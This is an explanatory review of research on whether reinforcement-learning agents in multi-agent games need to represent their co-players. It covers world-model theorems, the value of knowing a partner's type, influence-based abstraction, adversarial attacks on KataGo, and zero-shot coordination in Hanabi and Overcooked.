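Even the average can be misleading if a co-player has a lasting trait. Suppose an agent repeatedly tries to get through a door that a co-player can block. One co-player blocks at random on half of the attempts. A second is equally likely to be a type that always blocks or a type that never does. A third is equally likely to be a type that blocks 80% of the time or a type that blocks 20% of the time. The table shows the probability that each co-player blocks.

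| Co-player | First attempt | Second attempt, after a block | Second attempt, after getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always or never | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The first attempt is equally likely to fail in every case. After one block, the second co-player must be an always-blocker, so the next attempt is certain to fail. With the random co-player, the next attempt still fails half the time.

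The second co-player breaks the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In both attempts, the agent faces the same closed door and takes the same action, but the probabilities of the next state differ.

This also defeats the recovery procedure. Suppose the procedure gives an optimal agent a choice between "at most k blocks in ten attempts" and "more than k blocks". With the random co-player, the agent switches at k = 5, which gives an estimate of 0.45. The always-or-never co-player will block either zero times or ten, so for every k from 1 to 9 both alternatives have a 50% chance, and the agent can choose either without loss. Depending on how it breaks ties, the estimate could be as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.95.

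Making the co-player's type part of the state repairs the assumption but breaks two others. The agent can't observe the type, and since the type never changes, no sequence of actions leads from a state with an always-blocker to a state with a never-blocker. Adding the agent's past attempts to the state instead avoids the hidden variable, but some states still can't be reached from others, because an agent that has tried the door can never return to a state in which it hasn't.

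### One goal instead of many

Most agents trained on games also fail to meet the theorem's main condition, which concerns competence at many goals. A capture-the-flag agent learns to win. Nobody can ask it to get tagged at most three times in its next 20 visits to a corridor. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call the theorem's goals unnatural and calculate how much an agent's policy reveals if it is optimal for just one reward function. For an environment with N states and M actions, they find that the answer is exactly

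$$N\log_2 M \text{ bits.}$$

They assume full observation, a deterministic policy without memory, and no prior knowledge of the environment. With N states and M actions, there are Mᴺ possible policies, each optimal in an equal share of all possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the environments down by a factor of Mᴺ. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, like the one Richens and colleagues used, this provides about 46 bits of information. That is far too little to specify the full transition function, which consists of 1,900 independent probabilities.

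Suppose getting through the door earns the agent 10 points, a blocked attempt earns nothing, and taking the long way round earns 4. If the co-player blocks at random with probability q, the agent should try the door when 10(1 − q) is greater than 4, or when q is below 0.6. The optimal policy is therefore the same whether the co-player blocks 10% or 50% of the time. An agent trained only for this reward only needs to learn whether q is below 0.6.

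Later work has reduced the number of goals required. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as making a transition r times in a row or failing to make it m times in a row. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a partial world model from competence on a distribution of tasks that share one environment but have different rewards. Both results still require an agent that performs well on more than one task, so an agent trained on a single game could qualify only if researchers trained it to pursue various goals within that game.

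### Co-players that learn or remember

Co-players usually learn during training too, and when they do, there is no single P̄ to recover. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) and *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) both make this point.

Suppose a co-player learns to guard the door, and its probability of blocking rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 100 attempts. About 50 attempts will fail, so the recovery procedure would give an estimate near 0.5, which is wrong at both the start and the end. One could in principle add the co-player's network weights to the state, but the agent can't observe them and they may never return to their earlier values, so the type problem comes back on a larger scale.

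However, the theorem is about what an agent can do, not how it learned to do it, so researchers could freeze all the networks after training and then ask whether the agent is competent in the resulting environment. The scripted partners in the landmark task and the fixed-speed partners in the kitchen don't learn at all.

Even with frozen weights, a recurrent co-player acts on what it remembers as well as on the present state. This causes no difficulty if the memory is short and the agent can observe what it contains. For a tit-for-tat player in the prisoner's dilemma, the state only needs to include the previous round's moves. The agent observes these moves and can reach each of their four combinations from any other. A co-player that acts on a belief is harder to handle. If it goes to the pot because it saw onions there 50 steps ago, the state has to include what it saw, which the agent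 may not know.

### What the 2026 extension adds

Partial observation is normal in games, but the original theorem doesn't cover it. Cifuentes extends the theorem to this case and also allows the agent to act at random.

Randomness makes the agent's answers less informative. Faced with two alternatives that can't both happen, an agent that flips a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, without knowing anything about the environment. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below ½. The procedure looks for the point at which the agent's more probable first action changes, and the error is at most

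$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}}+\frac{2L}{3m}+\frac1m,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts (a goal depth of 101), the bound is 0.12. The original bound for deterministic agents was 0.07.

Surprisingly, the result for partial observation holds even if all states look the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make the required attempts, and wandering is an optimal way to make them. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, when it has to choose the more likely alternative. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. The result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred to observations instead of true states, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities at all.

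A co-player's type can count as part of the hidden state if it occasionally changes, but not if it is permanent, because the extension still assumes that every state is reachable from every other. For example, if after each attempt there is a 1% chance that a new co-player arrives, whose type is again random, the extension covers goals such as "try the door ten times while the co-player is an always-blocker, and get through at most k times".

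An agent that chooses well between such goals must know that always-blockers always block. But it doesn't need to know which type it is facing, because it can keep trying until it has made ten attempts with the right type. The extension would show that the agent knows what each type does. Probes for traits, such as the speed probes in the kitchen, instead test whether the agent represents which type of partner it has now.

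### When an agent must remember what a co-player did

A theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) fits this second question better. It also concerns a single agent under partial observation, but the goals are bets in which the agent must say, given the history so far, whether a certain sequence of actions will lead to a certain observation. Nayebi measures regret, the proportion by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible, and averages it over many bets, so the agent may do badly on some. The theorem doesn't require every hidden state to be reachable, so a co-player's type can be permanent.

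Consider two histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets. Let γ be the margin by which the probability of the outcome is above 50% after one history and below 50% after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories in a share q of the cases, its average regret is at least

$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

With the co-player that blocks either 80% or 20% of the time, the agent should bet on failure after a block and on success after getting through. Each bet has a 0.68 probability of being right, so the margin is 0.18. If the agent's memory never distinguishes the two histories, q is 1 and the agent's regret is at least 26%, because it averages 50% where 68% was possible. Any agent with lower regret on these bets must sometimes remember whether it was blocked. With the random co-player, the chance of success is 50% after either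 history, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to remember which one occurred.

Nayebi doesn't apply the theorem to other players, but the theorem supports something close to a claim about their traits. If two types of co-player can look the same when the agent decides, and its past experience with them justifies confident and opposite bets, then a successful agent must keep a record that distinguishes them.

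The record may be crude, because a bet depends only on whether a probability is above or below 50%. An agent could therefore treat a co-player that blocks 60% of the time exactly like one that blocks 90% of the time. Nayebi proves that this can happen even if the agent bets perfectly. Recovering the probabilities themselves requires tasks in which the agent chooses between betting on the outcome and entering lotteries with various known odds. In a game, choosing between the door and the long way round works like one such choice, with a threshold of 60%.

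### How far an extension could go

An extension is most plausible for agents that train with varied partners and then play with fixed ones, in games where the agent can infer a partner's type from its behaviour and that type changes the agent's best choice. Each such choice then works like one of Nayebi's bets. The kitchen agents that could assign jobs to their partners nearly fit this description, and their hidden states contained information about the partners' speeds.

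Changing partners also changes P̄, so doing well with many partners is a way of adapting to many environments. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. Population training resembles the conditions of the 2024 theorem more closely than a single game resembles those of the later theorem by Richens and colleagues. A proof is still needed to establish which sets of partners are varied enough.

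The main argument against extending these theorems to other agents is that they all concern predictions, and an agent can predict what a co-player will do without representing it as an agent. In the door example, if the co-player either always or never blocks the door, the agent only needs to remember that its last attempt failed. It would need to remember the same thing about a lock that is either broken or not.

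Some facts about co-players don't affect the predictions. Richens and colleagues point out that a transition function doesn't determine which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. If a co-player steps forward and a door closes in the same time step, P̄ is the same whether the co-player closed the door or the closing door moved the co-player.

Nayebi shows that a model of each action's effects generally can't determine what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a room has two doors, and the agent can try one at a time. Before each attempt, one possible co-player guards both doors or neither, with equal odds. Another guards one door, chosen at random. With either co-player, an attempt at either door fails half the time, whatever happened before. The first co-player plans to block the agent completely or let it in, while the second plans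 to always leave one door open. But no goal that depends only on which attempts succeed could force an agent to distinguish the two co-players.

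## When success requires information about another agent, and when it does not

An agent facing the two doors has no reason to distinguish the two kinds of guard, because both doors are equally good choices against either kind. More generally, an agent needs a fact about a co-player only if that fact changes which action is best and taking the wrong action reduces the agent's reward.

### What a partner's type is worth

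Suppose a partner in the kitchen completes 3 units a minute at one task and 1 at the other, and is equally likely to be better at onions or at serving. The agent completes 2 units a minute at either task. Every soup needs both tasks, so the team's output is the smaller of the two rates. If the agent knows the partner's type, it gives the partner the task it is better at, and the output is min(3, 2) = 2. If the agent guesses, it is wrong half the time. A wrong guess gives an output of min(1, 2) = 1, so the average is 1.5. Knowing the type raises the average output by 0.5 units a minute.

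In general, if θ is the partner's type, a the agent's action and u the reward, the value of knowing the type is

$$V=\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

V is never negative, and it is zero if one action is at least as good as every other for all types. If the agent can't change who does what, it has only one action, so V is zero. The partner's type still determines whether the team makes 2 units or 1, but the agent can't change the result. This fits the results of Mon-Williams and colleagues, whose kitchen agents encoded their partners' speeds least clearly when they couldn't assign the partner's task. V is also zero for a very slow agent. If the agent makes only 1 unit at either task, the team makes 1 unit however the two divide the work.

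An agent may need little memory to use even valuable information. Suppose the agent works for ten minutes and sees the output after each minute. It can start with either division of labour and swap the jobs whenever the output is 1. It then averages 1.5 units in the first minute and makes 2 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 19.5. An agent that knew the partner's type from the start would make 20, and one that stuck with its first guess would average 15. To follow the swapping rule, the agent needs only the latest output, not an estimate of the partner's speed, because the partner keeps the right job once it has it.

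### Equilibrium strategies against unknown opponents

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an agent can play well without knowing anything about its opponent. An equilibrium strategy π* guarantees

$$U(\pi^*,\sigma)\ge v \quad\text{for every opponent } \sigma,$$

where v, the value of the game, is the most that a player can be sure of earning on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, and v is 0. The table shows how each move does against an opponent that plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each.

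| Agent's move | Wins | Loses | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

The equilibrium strategy earns 0 against every opponent, including this one. The best response, always playing paper, earns 0.25 points a round, so knowing the opponent's habit is worth that much.

In rock-paper-scissors, playing paper because the opponent seems to favour rock is risky, since paper loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors. If an agent assigns probability p to its opponent playing rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time, and otherwise expects scissors every time, paper earns 0.25p − (1 − p) per round on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. The preference for rock also takes a while to detect. Each rock multiplies the odds that the opponent favours rock, rather than playing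 at random, by 1.5, and each other move multiplies them by 0.75. Starting from even odds, it takes about 50 rounds on average to reach 20 to 1 against an opponent that does favour rock, so an agent gives up very little in a short match by ignoring who its opponent is.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's exploitability as the amount by which a best response to it beats the value of the game. Exploitability is 0.25 for the opponent that favours rock, 1 for a player that always plays paper, and 0 for an equilibrium strategy. The paper notes that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. So self-play could, in principle, produce an agent that has no information about its opponent and that nobody can beat on average.

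This guarantee doesn't extend to games with shared rewards. In a two-player zero-sum game, strategies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium, but in a cooperative game they may do very badly together. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) demonstrates this with a tiny version of the card game Hanabi, in which only the first player sees the hand that was dealt and has to signal it to the others through its actions. Self-play can arrive at either of two signaling conventions. Across 30 self-play runs from different starting points, players from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate when they were put together. A player who knew which convention its partners used could have avoided this.

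### Hidden cards and hidden recipes

Poker is a zero-sum game in which good play depends on what the opponent may be holding. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) uses Kuhn poker, in which each player gets one card from a deck of only a Jack, a Queen and a King. A player who folds loses 1 point. If one player bets and the other calls, the player with the higher card wins 2 points.

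Say the agent has the Queen and checks, and the opponent bets. The opponent was equally likely to have the Jack or the King. It always bets with the King, and it bluffs with the Jack with probability η, so the chance that it has the Jack is now η/(1 + η). Calling wins 2 points against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for an average of

$$\frac{2\eta}{1+\eta}-\frac{2}{1+\eta}=-\frac{2(1-\eta)}{1+\eta}.$$

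Folding earns −1. Calling earns the same when η is 1/3, which is how often an optimal opponent bluffs. If the opponent bluffs half the time, calling earns −0.67, so the agent should call. If it bluffs one time in five, calling earns −1.33, so the agent should fold.

The right decision depends on the chance that the opponent has the Jack, but a policy doesn't have to represent that chance. It could be a table with one entry for each card and sequence of bets, such as how often to call with a Queen after a check and a bet. Training can adjust each entry according to the points won and lost, without calculating the probability of a Jack. Against an opponent that never changes, a probe for that probability would prove little, because the agent's card and the bets determine it.

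When opponents vary, the agent has to learn from earlier hands how often the current one bluffs. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues made this possible by having each opponent play 33 to 50 hands per episode and showing the agent the opponent's card from the previous hand. The opponent's other main choice is how often to call a bet with the Queen. The optimal rate for both choices is one third, and the agent has a winning counter-strategy if the opponent departs from it in either.

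In cooperative games, a partner may have information the agent lacks. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses an Overcooked task in which only one agent sees the recipe. The other has to infer it from its partner's behaviour, especially the ingredients the partner carries and puts in the pot. Success requires information from the partner, but that information is about the recipe. An agent could learn that the ingredient in its partner's hands predicts which soup earns a reward, without representing its partner as knowing anything. If some partners were unreliable, the agent would also have to work out which ones to follow.

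### How little information can suffice

A waiter who works with a cook may not need to know how the cook prepares the food, only how long it will take. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling use this example in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) to explain influence-based abstraction, which they introduced in *Influence-Based Abstraction for Multiagent Systems* (2012). Witwicki and Durfee presented an earlier version of the idea in *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs* (2010), for agents whose choices are mostly independent of each other.

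The method starts by picking out the agent's local state, which has to include everything that directly affects its observations and rewards. The next step is to find the influence sources, meaning the co-players' actions and outside variables that feed into the local state. One then calculates the probability I(u | D) of each combination u of these sources, given the relevant part D of the agent's local history. If s is the local state, a the agent's action and m′ the next value of something that a co-player affects, the agent can predict m′ with

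$$P(m'\mid s,D,a)=\sum_u P(m'\mid s,a,u)\,I(u\mid D).$$

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a best response computed from this smaller model achieves exactly the same value as one computed from the co-players' full policies and the complete state of the world.

The formula resembles the averaged transition function in the discussion of world models, except that it depends on history. Suppose the soup is ready after either five or ten minutes, with equal odds. The chance that it will take ten minutes is 50% at first, but 100% once the waiter has seen that it wasn't ready after five. The waiter has to remember that observation, but can ignore whether the cook spent the time chopping or boiling.

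The proof takes the co-players' policies as given, and computing the influence from them can be hard. Oliehoek and colleagues suggest that an agent that doesn't know the policies may do better to estimate the influence directly. A recurrent network trained on reward could learn to do something similar, since co-players affect what it learns only through the agent's observations and rewards.

An influence can still contain more information than the agent needs. The partner's speed is part of the influence because it affects when the soup appears, but knowing it doesn't help an agent that can't change who does which job. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) therefore merges models of another agent according to how much worse the modeling agent does when it confuses them.

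Pynadath and Marsella give the example of a simulated school bully who decides whether to pick on another pupil, taking into account how the teacher may punish him. Three weights define the teacher's character by how much she cares about each of three pupils. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 gives 66 possible teachers. The bully can merge teachers who would behave the same way, which Pynadath and Marsella call behaviour equivalence. He can also merge a teacher m with a teacher m′ if he loses nothing by preparing for m′ when he actually faces m, which is called utility equivalence.

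| What the bully distinguishes | Number of teachers left |
|---|---|
| Every combination of weights | 66 |
| Teachers who behave differently | 4 or 5 |
| Teachers it would be costly to confuse | 2 to 4 |

How much an agent needs to know about another depends on its own goals. The researchers also varied the bully's goals, which gave 66 types of bully. Seven of these needed only a single model of the teacher, which amounts to no model at all, if they accepted a loss of up to 10% of their expected utility. Another type needed four models even when it accepted a loss of 25%.

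Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, apply behavioural equivalence to decision models in which an agent keeps a list of candidate models of another agent and updates it over time. The list grows exponentially, so they keep one model from each group of models that predict the same behaviour. They also give a coarser method, which groups models that prescribe the same action at a single time step.

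A probe can fail because it tests for information the agent doesn't need. In the kitchen example, the best division of labour is the same whether the partner makes 3 units at onions and 1 at serving or 5 and 1, and the output is 2 either way. An agent that treated these partners alike would lose nothing, but a probe for the partner's exact speed would do poorly, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the agent had no information about its partner. It would be fairer to probe for which task the partner is better at.

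### Superhuman Go programs and unusual opponents

Go is a two-player zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board, so it has an optimal strategy that doesn't depend on the opponent. Nobody can calculate that strategy because the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues studied it, learned by self-play and plays far better than any human.

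Wang and colleagues used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute to train an adversary that beat it in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo doesn't detect that the group is in danger. It still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions per move.

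When KataGo looks ahead, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, as if it were playing a copy of itself. Its designers gave the network an extra output for the opponent's next move, but in self-play this only trained it to predict its own style. KataGo became superhuman while modeling only opponents that play like itself. The adversary instead predicted KataGo's moves by running KataGo's network.

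KataGo's loss doesn't show that it needed a model of the adversary, since amateurs can beat the adversary just by playing ordinary Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which are a feature of the board. A program could have avoided the trap by knowing that its opponent always played for a ring, or by judging rings correctly without knowing anything about its opponent.

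Tseng and colleagues tested three defences.

| Defence | Result of a further attack | Attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Starting some self-play games from positions with rings | Adversary won 92% of games | 8% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | Adversary won 90% of games | 26% |
| A vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | Ring attacks still worked | No figure |

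Over the nine rounds, the program learned to beat each adversary it trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. But later adversaries won with rings of a different size or position, or with different stones inside. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, so the program had apparently learned how to beat particular opponents without learning the general principle.

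The defence did make attacks harder when the program searched more. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that one new adversary won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but 4% when it examined 4,096. The adversary in the table did better than this one at high search settings, winning 42% of games even when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

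Since a different type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays its equal may learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails in positions those games never reach. More varied opponents might therefore help, even in a game where identifying the opponent is unnecessary, because they lead to positions that self-play misses.

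### Partners that succeed only with those they know

In the full game of Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours and numbers. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a private convention in which the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". Partners that trained together can score highly with this convention, but an agent that trained separately would think the hint was about blue cards.

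*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tests for this problem with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Its training method, Other-Play, uses symmetries of the game, such as the interchangeable colours in Hanabi, to discourage arbitrary conventions. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) controls how agents interpret each other's past actions, and at its first level the agents use no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 with copies of themselves and 17.36 in cross-play. First-level off-belief agents averaged 20.52 with copies of themselves, about 3.5 points lower, and 20.41 in cross-play, about 3 points higher. Like an equilibrium player in rock-paper-scissors, they did not have to identify the other agents.

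An agent can also fail with strangers for reasons unrelated to conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten agents separately in each of five standard Overcooked kitchens. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with their own partners and 59 with strangers. The researchers then collected situations that arose when different agents played together, and started self-play episodes from them. The agents still trained only with themselves, but their score with strangers rose to 140.

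The agents, then, failed with strangers largely because strangers led them into unfamiliar situations. An agent that had practised those situations could cope without knowing anything more about its partner. Gessler and colleagues conclude that such gaps in experience explain most of the failures. That is less clear in the Coordination Ring kitchen, where scores with strangers rose from 96 to 198 but were still 71 points below scores with familiar partners.

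They therefore designed new kitchens in which experience of more situations isn't enough. In some, one agent has to demonstrate the recipe to the other. In others, the partners have to agree on a signal during the episode, so no fixed convention will work. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares trained networks in these kitchens with programs written by language models. Each language model wrote a program for playing the game, tested it with copies of itself and revised it. "Strangers" in the table are agents from other runs of the same method.

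| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, strangers | Self-play with added situations, strangers | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe demonstration, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 |
| Signal agreed in play, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | 172 |
| Signal agreed in play, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | 218 |

The programs also did well at Yōkai, the card game in which Ruhdorfer and colleagues' agents showed no sign of inferring colours from a partner's moves. In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, the best programs averaged 6.9 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with an illustrative 5.7 for pairs of people and 0 for agents trained with Other-Play.

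Programs written by the same language model may work together because they share that model's habits, but Chirra and colleagues report that programs written by different companies' models also work together. They also found that some programs model a partner's responses and others form conventions during play. Because language models wrote them, the programs are not evidence of what emerges from training on reward. But their success does show that a player's own observations contain enough information to succeed with strangers in these games, so the trained networks must have failed to extract that information or to use it.

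### What built-in modelling adds

If reward alone doesn't teach a network to extract the information, a module trained for that purpose might help. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one called LIAM. A recurrent encoder turns the agent's own past observations and actions into a vector z, and a decoder has to reconstruct what the other agent is observing and doing from z alone. Training minimises

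$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(f_o(z_t)-o'_t\big)^2-\log f_\pi(a'_t\mid z_t)\Big],$$

where o′ and a′ are the other agent's observation and action, f_o and f_π are the decoder's two outputs, and H is the length of the episode. The policy receives z along with the agent's current observation. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, so the agent no longer needs access to the other agent's data.

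LIAM was tested in three games, each with ten fixed policies for the other agents. In one, two agents have to go to landmarks of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour, so they have to exchange messages. In another, two agents gather food, some of which they can collect only together. In the third, the LIAM agent is prey avoiding three predators.

The lower baseline was a recurrent policy trained on reward alone, and the upper baseline was an agent that could see the other agents' observations and actions even after training. In all three games, LIAM's average returns over five training runs were closer to the upper baseline than to the lower one. In the colour game, LIAM identified the agent's own colour with more than 90% accuracy after ten steps.

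An extra training task can improve a network even if the task has nothing to do with the other agent. To check for this, Papoudakis and colleagues trained a version of LIAM in the colour game to predict the agent's own next observation and action instead of the other agent's. This version earned the lowest returns of all those they tried, so the other agent's data mattered.

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that the most useful prediction depends on the game. Their system, MIX, has four recurrent encoders, trained to predict the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, the future state of the game and the agent's own future reward. Another layer learns how much weight to give each encoder. They tested MIX in Kuhn poker, food gathering, predator and prey, and a football game with six opponents. It broadly matched or outperformed three earlier modelling methods, including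 LIAM. Differences between methods generally grew as opponents became more diverse, as one would expect if knowing the opponent matters more when different opponents call for different responses.

The comparison with a no-modelling baseline is harder to interpret here than in the earlier study, because this baseline had no memory. In Kuhn poker, such an agent can't combine evidence from many hands, so any agent with memory has an advantage. In the football game and food gathering, the researchers also tested a memoryless policy trained on all four predictions and a policy with a single recurrent encoder as large as MIX's four combined. MIX did better than both, so neither memory nor the extra predictions can fully explain its advantage. But they didn't report results for a recurrent policy trained on reward alone, which would best show what modelling adds.

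A module can also reduce performance. One of the earlier methods, OMG, represents an opponent's intention as a future state of the game. In the predator game with the least varied opponents, it did worse than the baseline with no opponent model. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting the full state from a partial view.

Linear probes were also trained to identify the opponent from the encoders' output. The encoder for the agent's own future reward never had to predict anything about the opponent, but a probe could identify the opponent more accurately from its output than from an untrained encoder's. Learning to predict reward can therefore lead a network to encode information about a co-player, at least when the network is dedicated to that task.

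### Missing information or slow learning?

LIAM's encoder receives the same observations and actions as the recurrent baseline, so the baseline could in principle compute everything the encoder does. The gain must therefore come from training. The baseline may never have encoded the relevant facts about the other agent, or may have encoded them without learning to use them. It might also have learned to do both with more training, which stopped after about 40 million steps in the colour game and 10 million in the other two.

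Learning from reward alone is likely to be slow. Information about a partner increases reward only if the policy acts on it, and the policy can't act on it until the network encodes it. In the kitchen example, a network that has started to encode the partner's type still earns 1.5 units a minute until it also learns to assign jobs accordingly. The module avoids this problem because it is trained on the accuracy of its predictions, whether or not the policy uses them yet. It also gets a correct answer to learn from at every step, whereas reward may come only when the team delivers a soup.

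*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports that a Hanabi method using beliefs about hidden information needed as little as a fifth of the training frames that strong competing methods used. But the method also learned from recorded games before it started playing, so the reduction doesn't come from modelling beliefs alone.

Reward alone is sometimes enough for agents to succeed, as it was for those of Weis and colleagues in the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent's move affects the agent's reward in every round of that game, so the feedback is immediate. The games in which modules helped delay feedback longer or hide more of the other agent's behavior.

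Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by probing the recurrent baseline at several points in training. If probes could predict the other agent's actions as accurately from the baseline's hidden state as from LIAM's encoder, the baseline would have the information but use it poorly. If they couldn't, training the baseline for longer would show whether the information eventually appears.

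Another experiment would start with a trained LIAM agent, switch off the prediction task and continue training the whole network, including the encoder, on reward alone. If the agent kept both its high returns and its information about the other agent, reward would be enough to maintain the information, and the baseline's difficulty would be discovering it. If the information faded while returns stayed high, the agent would not have needed it, and the module's benefit would have come from helping the agent find a good policy.
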